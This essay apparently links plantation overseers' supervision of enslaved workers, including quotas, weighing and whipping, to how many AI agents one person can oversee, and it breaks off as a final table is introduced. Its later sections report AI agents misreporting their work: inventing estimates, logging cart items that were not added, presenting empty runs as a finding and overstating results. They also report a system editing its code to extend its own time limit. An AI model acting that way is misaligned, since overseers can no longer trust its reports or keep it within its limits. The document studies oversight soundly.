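Much of the evidence that overseers were brutal and incompetent comes from the planters who employed them, and who could blame them for the whippings they carried out. In 1745 one Virginia planter called two of his overseers "slubbering sons of bitches". Thomas Jefferson ranked overseers lowest in Virginia society. In *Masters of Violence* (2018), the historian Tristan Stubbs argues that planters' contempt grew during the eighteenth century because they increasingly wanted to see themselves as enlightened and kind.

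Sandy, in her book on the same period, agrees that some overseers were rogues, but finds many skilled farmers and craftsmen among them. Some owned enslaved people themselves, and others were gentlemen learning to be planters. Overseers bargained hard. Washington's correspondence, for example, records two in Virginia who won raises two years running. Their employer had resolved to refuse the second raise, but he could not find anyone as good for less. In 1776, when a planter attacked overseers in the *Virginia Gazette*, an overseer wrote back to mock him and signed himself "not ashamed" to be one.

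Overseer turnover had several causes. Owners dismissed bad overseers, and good ones left to farm for themselves. In 1798 the Virginia planter Alexander Spotswood dismissed a man even though he had never "had a better overseer", because the man's many friends fed their horses on Spotswood's grain.

One of the Ball family's first recorded overseers, John Moreton, lasted about a month in 1813. John Ball Jr paid him off with three months' wages and remarked that this was more than he deserved. John Cox lasted five years, until Ball decided he could not do the whole job. A few years later Ball's brother Isaac hired Cox for another plantation, perhaps because he preferred a man whose faults he knew. The family had seven plantations in 1810, so at the coast's average tenure for overseers they would have needed about two new ones a year.

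### Contracts and written rules

Owners tried to control overseers through written instructions and contracts. *Plantation and Frontier Documents*, a collection that Ulrich B. Phillips introduced, includes instructions to managers from as early as 1759. James Henry Hammond, the South Carolina planter who failed to abolish tasks at Silver Bluff, listed 29 duties in his model contract. His overseer had to be with the hands unless he was on other business for Hammond, and needed permission to be away for a night or a whole day.

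Schantz compared eight contracts that the Ball brothers made between 1813 and 1825. The contracts set out the overseer's pay and privileges and normally let the owner dismiss him at any time. Moreton's 1813 contract had no rules on how he should treat the people he supervised. By 1818, John Ball's contract for the same plantation required "moderation and humanity" and forbade the overseer to beat anyone with sticks. Schantz infers that Moreton's conduct prompted the change.

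The rules had little effect unless someone enforced them. In 1827 another Ball overseer, Thomas Finklea, found sheep bones in a garden and had a man called Daniel flogged "day and night" to make him name his accomplices, but Daniel named nobody. Finklea described this in a letter to Ball, so he presumably didn't expect to lose his job for it.

Hammond could forbid absence because it was easy to define. He could not write an equally clear rule about how hard to drive people in a wet June, though such decisions probably mattered more to the crop and to the workers. A rule against beating with sticks was clear, but the owner had to rely on others to tell him when the overseer broke it.

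### Letters and visits

Absent owners relied heavily on letters, which the overseer usually wrote. In 1827 John Page reported that six or seven people had stood idle in a field and ignored the driver's order to resume work. One of them, Gibby, threatened to run away and said he could take a thousand lashes "from his master but no body else". Page did not record what he had said to provoke this. Schantz suspects that Page feared he had pushed people too hard and wanted to turn Ball's attention to Gibby's conduct instead.

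An owner could discover on a visit what his overseer's letters had hidden. When John Ball arrived at Limerick plantation in May 1831 to divide the hands between two drivers, his overseer, Stephen Herren, was away. The rice was not fully planted, which was serious so late in the spring, and the fences needed repair. Ball also found a man called Simon working in Herren's yard, though Herren had told him that Simon was in the field. Herren kept his job, and Schantz suggests this was because Ball could not find a replacement in the planting season.

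Overseers asked for visits too, because they had less authority than the owner. In 1830 William Turner tried to punish a woman by locking her in a closet. Four field hands took her away and told him they would die before she went in. Turner begged Ball to come the next evening and tell him "where in I am to blame". McCauley, whom Schantz considers perhaps the best of the Balls' overseers, also sent for his employer more than once. He could not change his driver without Ball's approval.

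The $10 a hand does not include these visits. An owner hired an overseer partly to save his own time, then spent some of that time settling disputes and checking what the overseer had told him. In 1800 the elder John Ball complained that without competent overseers all the planning fell to him and he was "almost fretted out of [his] life".

As another check, Laurens had Massey write reports on his overseers, including the white ones, review inventories, and settle disputes between overseers and enslaved workers. This second layer of supervision was much like an AI model that checks other agents' work, and it gave Laurens information that did not come from the overseers themselves. But he had to trust Massey, who had interests of his own and whom Laurens could sell. Massey kept that trust, and the family still relied on him after Laurens's death.

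Even an overseer who lived on the plantation missed a lot. During the rice harvest of 1817, James Hales found that about a dozen workers had no hooks for cutting the rice and that the plantation's grindstone had disappeared. He suspected that people had let someone steal it. With so many tools missing, he could not tell whom to blame.

### Whether tasks saved supervisors

The few available ratios of workers to supervisors point against the claim, made by planters who favoured tasks, that the task system made constant supervision unnecessary. If it did, rice plantations should have had more workers per supervisor than cotton plantations with gangs. McCauley had the equivalent of about sixty full hands on a rice plantation, where he presumably set tasks as his neighbours did. Each overseer on the Mississippi estate Olmsted described had well over a hundred, working in gangs.

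That comparison does not refute the planters, because the number of people per overseer depended largely on the size of the plantation. McCauley, for example, could not have supervised 200 people on a plantation that had 119. South Carolina law could also oblige a rice planter to keep a white man on the plantation even if the work did not need one, and planters who left for the malaria season needed someone to manage while they were away. The law and these absences would both have put more overseers on the rice coast than the task system required.

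Counting drivers would test the claim better, since they did most of the direct supervision. But the census recorded the age and sex of enslaved people and not their work, so it doesn't show who was a driver or which plantations set tasks. A historian would need plantation records that list drivers and field hands on estates of similar size under the gang and task systems.

Task labour may have reduced the hours of supervision but not the number of supervisors. A driver on a rice plantation could leave the field once the last task was done, while a driver with a cotton gang usually had to stay until dark.

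## Measuring output: quotas, scales and account books

A driver could leave the field after the last task only because everyone knew in advance how much work a task required. Morgan collected typical daily tasks from the 1750s to the 1860s, using farm journals, travellers' accounts, plantation papers and the testimony of freed people. The table gives the lowest and highest amounts he found for six of these tasks.

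| Daily task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Threshing rice | 600 sheaves | 600 sheaves |
| Splitting rails | 100 | 125 |
| Digging ditches | 500 square feet | 700 square feet |
| Picking cotton | 70 pounds | 100 pounds |
| Ginning cotton | 20 pounds | 30 pounds |
| Sorting cotton | 30 pounds | 60 pounds |

Most of these amounts hardly changed. A hundred rails was a day's work in the 1750s and still a common task a century later. The range of figures for picking and ginning comes mostly from differences within a single period. The clearest exception is sorting, where the task rose from 30–50 pounds to 60.

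Tasks did change when the work changed, as with the larger squares in tidewater rice fields. Pounding rice was no longer a task once machines did it. Morgan's figures are norms, and Pruneau found that tasks differed between plantations, so some owners may have asked for more.

### Why owners rarely raised a task

The law let an owner set almost any task he liked. The proslavery pamphleteer who claimed in 1822 that every plantation had the same task wrote that an owner would not exceed it because he would face "the reproach of his neighbors" and his workers would become too discontented to be of much use. The pamphleteer wanted to make owners look restrained, but Olmsted, who opposed slavery, described the same limits. He wrote that custom had settled the ordinary tasks and that a planter who kept ignoring it risked "a general stampede to the 'swamp'".

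A few runaways could have made a higher task unprofitable. If a planter with sixty hands raised the task by a tenth and six people ran away, the other fifty-four would do slightly less work in total than the sixty had done before. He might also unsettle nearby plantations, where his workers had friends and relatives, which could be why neighbours objected.

Fixed tasks could be unfair, because two squares of the same size could take very different amounts of work. In 1767 a group of South Carolina field workers took a quarrel with their driver to the owner, Richard Hutson, in Charleston. He asked why they could not finish as the others did, and they answered that their tasks were harder. Hutson sympathized because he knew that tasks could differ greatly, and one of the men had spent two days on a single task. On another plantation, Liverpool, Moosa and Dutay ran away in December 1773 after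 being punished for not finishing their threshing in time. Morgan thinks such conflicts shaped the tasks as much as changes in technique did, and that most lowcountry plantations had reached a settlement by the early nineteenth century.

Completing the customary task did not always protect workers from punishment. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, quote John Edwin Fripp, a South Carolina planter who whipped nearly all his cotton pickers one day in October 1858 because "they do not go over more than a task a day".

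### The ratchet effect

Fripp's workers had good reason to hide from him how much more they could pick. If an owner raises tomorrow's quota whenever someone does more today, workers protect themselves by holding back. This is called the ratchet effect, after a mechanism that turns in only one direction.

*Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (Baptist 2016) gives an example from the memoir of John Brown, who escaped from slavery in Georgia. Brown's owner, Thomas Stevens, would choose two or more of the strongest workers and have them race at hoeing or picking for a prize such as an old hat. He timed them with a watch and used the winner's pace to calculate a day's work for everyone. Olmstead and Rhode found that picking contests were rare, and they suspect that enslaved people dreaded them because the results could be used to set everyone's quota.

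An owner could avoid the problem by promising never to raise the quota. Suppose a woman can hoe a quarter of an acre in eight hours at full speed, and the working day lasts twelve hours. If the owner raises the quota for anyone who finishes early, she gains four free hours once and must then hoe three-eighths of an acre every day. She does better to spread the quarter acre over twelve hours, with a driver standing by the whole time. If she believes the owner's promise, she can finish by early afternoon, and both she and the driver can go home. The owner gives up the extra eighth of an acre, but he was unlikely to get it anyway, because she had no reason to reveal that she could do it.

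Owners had difficulty making the promise believable, since no court would have enforced it. Custom helped, because an owner who broke the promise risked his neighbours' disapproval and the flight of the people he enslaved. These limits on his power could therefore work to his advantage. Barzel's argument that a standard task stopped people from hiding their strength depends on the same promise. Baptist adds that fixed tasks reduced resistance and owners' spending on supervision and food.

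Frederick Taylor, the engineer who developed scientific management, understood the ratchet effect among free factory workers, who could quit if a manager demanded too much. Enslaved workers could only slow down, hide how much they could do or run away, so their owners had less reason to keep a promise.

### Weighing each person's cotton

Upland cotton planters generally did not promise people at the harvest that they could stop once they had met their quota. People picked from first light until dark and then carried their cotton to a scale. Charles Ball, whom a trader had brought from Maryland to South Carolina in 1805, picked 38 pounds on his first day, when most of the other men picked 50 to 60. He understood that 38 pounds was now his minimum and that the overseer would whip him if he brought in less the next day. According to Baptist, once people could meet a quota consistently, the overseer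 wrote a higher one on the slate.

Israel Campbell began picking in Mississippi about twenty years later. His quota was 100 pounds, and the planter and overseer had told him he would get a lash for every pound he fell short. One evening, knowing he had picked no more than ninety pounds, he left his basket at the scale and hid in a hut. The planter came after him with a lantern, a bullwhip and four stakes, and said, "I will settle with you now."

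J. W. Monett, a Mississippi doctor, gave a milder account in the 1830s, which Olmstead and Rhode quote in their 2008 study. The overseer looked down the weights on his slate and called out anyone who had brought in less than usual. If he did not accept the person's explanation, he gave them ten, twenty or fifty lashes. Monett wrote that only people who had been idle suffered, but it was the overseer who decided who had been idle.

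Weighing each basket once a day took little labour and measured individual output precisely. Many planters watched the pickers as well, although they could have used the scale to save on supervision. John Brown recalled that if he slowed down for a minute, someone whipped him. He started with a quota of 100 pounds a day and eventually reached 160.

### Thomas Affleck's account books

Overseers often copied the weights from their slates into a ledger. Printers were selling ready-ruled cotton books by the 1810s. The most popular was the *Plantation Journal and Account Book*, which Thomas Affleck, a Mississippi nurseryman and farm journalist, first published in 1847. He soon offered separate volumes for plantations with up to 40, 80 and 120 workers. They had pages for daily picking and forms for the names, ages and prices of enslaved people, births and deaths, livestock, equipment and the weight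 of each bale. By one estimate, he sold two to three thousand copies a year. In a copy from the Eustatia plantation in Mississippi, two pages for a single week in October 1860 contain about 260 weights for 54 people.

Owners also used the books to check overseers. In 1834 President Andrew Jackson complained to his son that their plantation had produced at most 120,000 pounds of unginned cotton, when the information they had received indicated at least 180,000. Jackson told his son to get a cotton book, have each hand's picking recorded daily and make the overseer responsible for its accuracy. Affleck's almanac for 1854 called it "preposterous" to leave a business worth $50,000 or more to an overseer who could not keep accurate records.

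The historian Caitlin Rosenthal's essay *Slavery's Scientific Management* treats the printed account books as evidence that plantations were modern businesses, and there is a good case for this. A planter who filled in the forms could compare each worker with the others and with the previous year, and track changes in the prices of the people he owned. Accounting historians have judged plantation bookkeeping to be as sophisticated as that of Northern industry. In 2008 Olmstead and Rhode themselves called the picking records precursors of the time-and-motion studies that Taylor introduced decades later.

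By 2014 Olmstead and Rhode were more cautious. They had collected individual picking records from 113 plantations, covering all or part of 396 crop years. Half of the plantations had records for two years or fewer. Of the 67 with records for more than one year, 30 had a gap of at least a year. Some books have since been lost, but gaps within surviving volumes show that people often stopped recording for months or years. A separate study of more than fifty plantation books from Alabama and Mississippi found that their keepers departed significantly from Affleck's instructions.

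None of the printed account books that Olmstead and Rhode examined had a form for recording a field's size, crops, drainage or fertiliser. The books also had no forms for whippings, or for payments to enslaved people for produce they had grown. A few planters drew up their own tables of output by field.

This reply is convincing about long-term planning but less so about daily control. An owner with two years of picking weights and no record of his fields could not have told whether a better harvest came from the workers, the soil or the weather. But an overseer needed only the previous day's slate to punish someone for picking less, so incomplete accounts could still be used effectively to coerce workers.

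### Why picking rates rose fourfold

The picking records are also the main evidence in a dispute about how far violence raised output. In their 2008 study, Olmstead and Rhode used about 705,000 daily entries from 142 plantations. They estimate that the average amount of upland cotton a person picked in a day rose from 28 pounds in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862, or 2.3 per cent a year. Baptist accepts the rise but calls it a 400 per cent increase, although a fourfold rise is an increase of 300 per cent.

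Baptist argues, there and in his book *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), that planters achieved most of this through torture. They measured what each person could pick, demanded more and whipped those who fell short, which forced people to find faster ways of working. Some learned to pick with both hands at once, as Solomon Northup said a woman named Patsey did. Baptist cites about fifty formerly enslaved people who described the quotas and whippings, some in nineteenth-century memoirs and others in 1930s interviews. He argues that they had little reason to invent this. White abolitionists believed slave labour was inefficient and did not ask how fast people picked, while many of the later interviewers were white Southerners unlikely to encourage such stories.

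In *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015), Olmstead disputes that planters kept finding more effective ways to beat people for missing quotas, though he does not deny that overseers beat them. Slavery was already vicious in 1800, he writes, and he asks why owners then would have settled for a quarter of what later owners got. He adds that one person's picking could vary by 30 per cent or more from day to day, so quotas must have gone down as well as up. Monett's account suggests a looser system, in which overseers compared the weight each person picked with their usual amount and sometimes accepted an excuse.

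Critics also complain that Baptist stretched his sources until he was putting words in enslaved people's mouths, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Olmstead and Rhode (2018), in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, accuse him and two other historians of mishandling evidence. These are serious charges against his interpretation, but they do not discredit the many separate accounts of weighing and whipping.

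Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the rise in picking rates to Mexican cotton and its descendants, whose larger bolls made picking easier. In August 1826, 27 workers near Huntsville, Alabama, caused "unusual excitement" by picking 8,921 pounds of Mexican cotton in two days, about 165 pounds per worker per day.

Olmstead and Rhode's best evidence comes from the Stirling plantation in Louisiana, where in 1847 people picked a new cotton variety called Mastodon on 4 of the season's 86 picking days. Comparing the same 58 people and allowing for the time of year, they find that picking rates were 32 per cent higher on those days. The punishments presumably did not change for those four days, so the new variety probably caused the increase, although four days is a small sample.

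At Oakland, another Louisiana plantation, people picking an older variety of cotton averaged 74 pounds a day in October between 1811 and 1817. On two October days in 1866, twenty freed men and women, probably picking a Mexican hybrid, averaged 157 pounds, more than twice as much. This is hard for Baptist to explain because they were no longer enslaved, though some of them may have learned to pick quickly under the threat of the whip.

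Baptist has his own evidence from cotton grown without slavery. Picking rates seem to have stopped rising after 1865 and may have fallen, and Olmstead and Rhode also found much lower rates on other plantations just after the war, so force probably did affect how fast people worked. Baptist also points out that the British brought American seeds, gins and planters to India and still could not compete with the South. This evidence is weaker because cotton had to adapt to each new place. Fresh Mexican seed reportedly gave no more than half a crop in its first year or two in the Mississippi Valley, so American seed could have failed in India regardless of who picked the cotton.

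Sea island cotton is the most disputed case. Picking rates for it hardly changed between 1800 and 1860. Olmstead and Rhode take this as evidence that seeds explain the gains elsewhere, because coastal planters also had whips but their cotton had not become comparably easier to pick. Baptist rejected this comparison in the guest post *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* because the coast used the task system. Morgan's table supports him, since it includes a task for picking. With a fixed task, the daily weight would have stayed the same even if the plants had become easier to pick. One reader of the post asked why planters would keep daily picking books under the task system. They may have wanted to check that everyone had finished.

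Olmstead also notes that output per worker grew little in rice and tobacco. Baptist's point about tasks accounts for rice but not tobacco, because tobacco planters used closely watched gangs. If planters kept finding more effective ways to use violence, output per worker should have risen in tobacco too. A defender of Baptist could answer that the method worked only where an overseer could weigh each person's output every evening, which was impossible when people were weeding tobacco or picking worms off it.

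The timing fits the seed explanation better. In the newer cotton states, picking rates grew fastest in the 1820s and 1830s, as Mexican varieties spread. They reached about 111 pounds a day in 1840 but only 125 by 1862. Whipping as the main cause would not easily explain this slowdown, although worsening insect damage after 1840 may have held rates down. The move to better land explains only part of the increase, because rates also rose by nearly 1.9 per cent a year on the same plantations. Still, Olmstead and Rhode often do not know which variety people were picking, and they reached their conclusion largely by ruling out other causes.

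Both explanations can be partly right. Suppose people picked at 60 per cent of their physical limit in 1801 and at 90 per cent in 1862. Greater effort would then have raised output by half, and a further 2.7-fold increase would have had to come from better plants, land and skill. For effort alone to explain the rise, people in 1801 must have been picking at no more than a quarter of their limit, which is hard to believe given Ball's description of the women and children who picked faster than he did in 1805.

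Ball's memoir also suggests that experience mattered. He thought nobody who first saw a cotton field at twenty-five would ever become a fast picker. In 1801 few people in the upland South had grown up picking cotton, but by 1860 many had, so the average picking rate would probably have risen somewhat even with the same plants and the same overseers.

Baptist is most persuasive when he argues that owners benefited when cotton became easier to pick. Under a fixed task, pickers would have had a shorter day. Where the overseer raised the quota as people picked more, the owner got the extra cotton and the pickers still worked until dark.

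### What the scales did not register

Pickers found ways to add weight. Some hid rocks, dirt or melons in their baskets, and George Womble remembered people sprinkling white sand on cotton that was still wet with dew. Overseers punished those they caught, and also whipped people for "trashy" cotton with leaves in it. They had to inspect the cotton to find any of this, because a scale shows only total weight.

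The weight recorded for one person could also include cotton that someone else had picked. Austin Grant recalled people stealing cotton from one another's baskets, and Thomas Cole said that small children could add what they picked to their parents'. In Georgia, a woman named Nancy slipped out to pick by moonlight because her quota was unusually high, so an overseer who saw only her total would have concluded that she could meet the quota in an ordinary day.

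Even an accurate picking weight did not measure what the planter sold, because the cotton still had its seeds in it. On Francis Terry Leak's Mississippi plantation, 100 pounds of picked cotton gave about 26 pounds of fibre in the early 1840s and about 30 pounds in the mid-1850s. Leak chose his seeds partly for their fibre yield. This 15 per cent gain in fibre per pound picked did not appear in the picking weights.

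By harvest, it was too late to trace damage done earlier in the year. If someone cut through young plants with a hoe in May, there was less cotton to pick in October, but the loss was spread across everyone's baskets. Tools were only slightly easier to check. Affleck's equipment inventory could show at the next count that a hoe was missing, but not who had let one rust.

Picking weights could vary by 30 per cent from day to day, which made exhaustion especially hard to recognise from them. A low figure might mean that someone was tired, ill or idle, or had been picking a poor patch. An overseer who treated every low figure as idleness could end up injuring tired workers. Williamson Pease saw a man caught and whipped until his back was raw, then sent to work the next day. The man gave out and could not return until the others had picked over the cotton three times. One of Affleck's books would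 have shown his absence as a row of blanks beside his name, but it had no form for recording the whipping that caused it.

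## How many AI agents one person can oversee

A planter could weigh a picker's cotton in seconds, though the weight left out much about the day's work. People who run AI agents rarely have a check that quick. They have to read the report, open the spreadsheet or test the program, and the time this takes limits how many agents they can run at once. Drivers did most of the watching on the Mississippi estate Olmsted described, so its hundred-odd hands per overseer don't show how many agents one person can oversee.

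### A formula from robot control

Researchers studying people who controlled several robots came across the same limit more than twenty years ago. In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term fan-out for the number of robots one operator can handle. Applied to AI agents, the usual formula is:

agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended + time it needs from the person) ÷ time it needs from the person

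Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the person has time to attend to six others, so the formula gives seven agents. If the person also spends 15 minutes checking each result, the same agent needs 20 minutes of attention and the formula gives 2.5.

In robot research, the unattended time was how long an operator could ignore a robot before its performance became unacceptable. That point is fairly easy to see when the robot is a vehicle stuck in a ditch, but an AI agent can make a wrong assumption in its fifth minute, work for another 25 and deliver a tidy answer. The user would count 30 minutes of unattended work, though only the first five were acceptable.

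A high fan-out is not always a good sign, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's page about that model, reports simulations in which Astra took about 40 minutes over a computer task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. If each task needs 20 minutes of attention, one person can run almost five agents with the slower model but only three with the faster one. He or she finishes three tasks an hour either way, because that is all an hour of attention will cover:

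tasks per hour = 60 ÷ minutes of attention per task

A firm whose employees each run many agents may therefore just have slow agents. OpenAI's times are simulated and have not been shown to apply to ordinary office work, but the same reasoning applies when comparing agents of any two speeds.

The formula also assumes that agents finish one at a time, but in practice several may finish together and have to wait. If both times for the seven agents vary randomly around their averages of 30 and 5 minutes, a standard queueing calculation (with exponentially distributed times) gives a person who is busy for 81 per cent of the day and finishes 9.8 tasks an hour instead of 12. Each time an agent needs attention, it waits about eight minutes on average.

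Switching between jobs takes time too. If the five minutes of attention are split between two interruptions, and the person needs two minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, each agent takes nine minutes and the fan-out drops from 7 to 4.3.

The formula never gives less than one agent. It gives 1.25 agents when a result takes two hours to check, even if the person could have done the whole job in an hour. Anyone using it also needs to compare the time the work takes with and without an agent.

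### Three jobs at once

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent operates a web browser, writes code and handles files. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions the agent cannot undo.

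In the first study, each person ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. Overall, 16 of 31 results were wrong, even though the participants knew that researchers were observing them.

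The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. When the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price, it usually estimated one. This happened to six people. Only three noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added and the user believed it, though the cart held only two.

Some people noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was taking prices from somewhere other than the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Others checked closely only when something in the final answer seemed unlikely. That saves a lot of time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks just like a real one.

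Eight of the twelve said they would like to leave the agent running while they did something else, largely because it was slow. But nine found the text, screenshots and plans too long or repetitive, and one said that if they didn't check at once, "it's hard for me to go back". The two minutes allowed above for catching up may be too short for a long job.

The study doesn't show how much of this came from running three jobs at once, because nobody did the same jobs one at a time. People might have made mistakes on the aquarium question even if it had been their only job. The results do show that the person and agent together performed poorly, so a manager can't assume that having a person involved makes the work safe.

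Users would also still have some work to do with better agents. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one only the weekend prices. Several people changed their minds after seeing partial results, for example by adding food to an order once they saw the menu. Even an agent that never made a factual mistake would need some of the user's attention for choices like these, and if it asked about every one, it would hardly be running unattended.

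### Finding the error in a finished answer

In the second study, people returned to a job that an agent had finished and judged whether its answer was right. To reduce how much they had to read, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a mark beside each requirement the agent had met.

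| Summary | Right judgements, all answers | Wrong answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked text | 63% | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 77% | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification and spent the most time on it. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The times are also somewhat high because people were thinking aloud and typing out their reasons.

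People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked sensible, or that they would have done the task the same way. The flowchart showed the process most clearly, and people using it recognised the fewest wrong answers. An agent can follow a good plan and still misread a web page, and a person can't detect that error from the plan alone.

For the third study, the researchers used what they had learned to build a new display. It showed the specification beside the full record of the agent's steps and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and a version of the original. On each, they reviewed four finished answers, two right and two wrong. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

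With the new display, people took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, down from 271. Across all answers, the average time fell only from 233 seconds to 221. Accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful.

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two answers. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one's links and highlighting did not help this group catch more errors. The two extra successes were both correct answers that users of the old display had rejected.

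The new display did make people more confident. Those who approved a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, and the researchers suspect that incorrect check marks added to the confidence. One participant explained that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the results must be correct.

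With only twelve participants, the estimates are very uncertain. The range of plausible effects on the time to find an error includes zero, and the range for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The agents ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, both well behind the models of late 2026. Newer agents should produce fewer wrong answers, but nothing in these studies suggests that people have become better at recognising them.

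The new display slightly speeds up checking. With agents that run for 30 minutes, cutting the average check from 233 seconds to 221 raises the fan-out from 8.7 to 9.1, but the formula counts a wrong approval as a finished check.

### A right answer from one fly

An answer can be correct even when the work behind it is unacceptable. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine analysis.

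One test used video of fruit flies under a small light that went on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed in the light and in the dark by averaging the speed of each fly and then averaging across the group. Its final figures fell within the allowed margin, and the laboratory at first counted the run as a success. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to represent all the others. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

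One person could oversee a great many agents if checking each one only meant comparing a number with the expected answer, which takes seconds. The laboratory had an expected answer only because this was a test. A scientist using the same agent on new data would not have one, and would have to review the method because a less typical fly would have given a false result. That review takes far longer.

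Reading everything agents write is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite an earlier study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, longer than many people would need to look up the answer themselves.

Ryo had a quicker way to check another task, in which the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. He looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. Ryo could see this at a glance because he knew how flies walk, but someone without his training might have to read the code. The number of agents a person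 can oversee therefore depends partly on how well they know the subject.

Even his plot can miss some mistakes. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, it attaches every label to the neighbouring frame of video, but the code runs without an error and the plot still looks plausible.

People can also reduce how closely they need to watch an agent by setting limits before it starts. They can restrict which files it may open, cap its spending or require approval before it deletes anything. These limits help only if the agent can't change them. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system that ran its own experiments under a time limit. When some experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

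Passi and Singh plausibly argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people relax. Someone who checks ten results a day from an agent that is wrong once in a hundred times will find, on average, one error every two working weeks. After a month of correct results, it takes some discipline to read the next one as carefully as the first. A reliable agent may still do less harm overall than a bad one under an alert supervisor, but there is reason to doubt that a person who caught most errors in a one-hour study would keep catching them all year.

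They also warn that companies can leave users responsible for failures the users had no real chance of preventing. Planters did much the same when they blamed overseers for poor crops. An employee who can pause any of thirty agents is formally in charge of all of them, but the pause button is of little use if the employee cannot tell when to press it.

### How much checking real work still needs

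The jobs in the user studies were short questions whose answers people could look up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing charts, writing short research reports, studying AI data centres and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

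In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent. They write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on those that called for judgement.

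While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the write-up would have seen an interesting result with a precise percentage. To catch the error, the supervisor would have had to ask why so many runs were empty and check the settings.

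Epoch published another round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. A high rank on the index did not mean that a person could skip checking the model's work.

When an agent scores 65 per cent, a person may still have more than 35 per cent of the work left, because they have to find the errors before fixing them. Suppose a reviewer judges a report on twenty equally important points, and the agent has missed seven. The reviewer doesn't know which seven, so they have to check all twenty. If the agent improves and misses only one, the reviewer has less to fix but still has to check every point. Checking time therefore falls more slowly than the number of errors, at least until the agent is so dependable that someone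 decides to skip part of the check.

Epoch has reached that stage with one job, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. Charts are a favourable case because an experienced person can judge much of a chart by looking at it. The number of agents one person can oversee may rise in jumps as more jobs reach this stage.

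The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* suggests why experts still have to check AI work closely. It describes a set of 91 tasks, of which the leading model, the earlier Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3 per cent. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerged from comparing several sources. These descriptions imply that the better the model, the more of the reviewer's time goes on finding its errors.

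In the other test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for training AI models and compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A person who relied on the agents' own reports could have saved hours of checking but been misled about what the agents had achieved.

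Checking an agent's work can also cost more than running the agent. The Decoder reports prices per task from about four cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. If a person costs $60 an hour, 20 minutes of checking costs $20. That person's time is nearly the whole cost of the task with the cheap model and about two-fifths with the expensive one. By comparison, the overseers on the Mississippi estate cost a few per cent of what the enslaved workers produced. Choosing the cheapest agent is a false economy if it adds even a few minutes to each check.

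### Anything from two agents to nine

These measurements give some idea of how widely the fan-out can vary. The table assumes that every agent runs for 30 minutes and needs attention only for the check. The first two times come from the user studies, and the last comes from the log of the presidents question.

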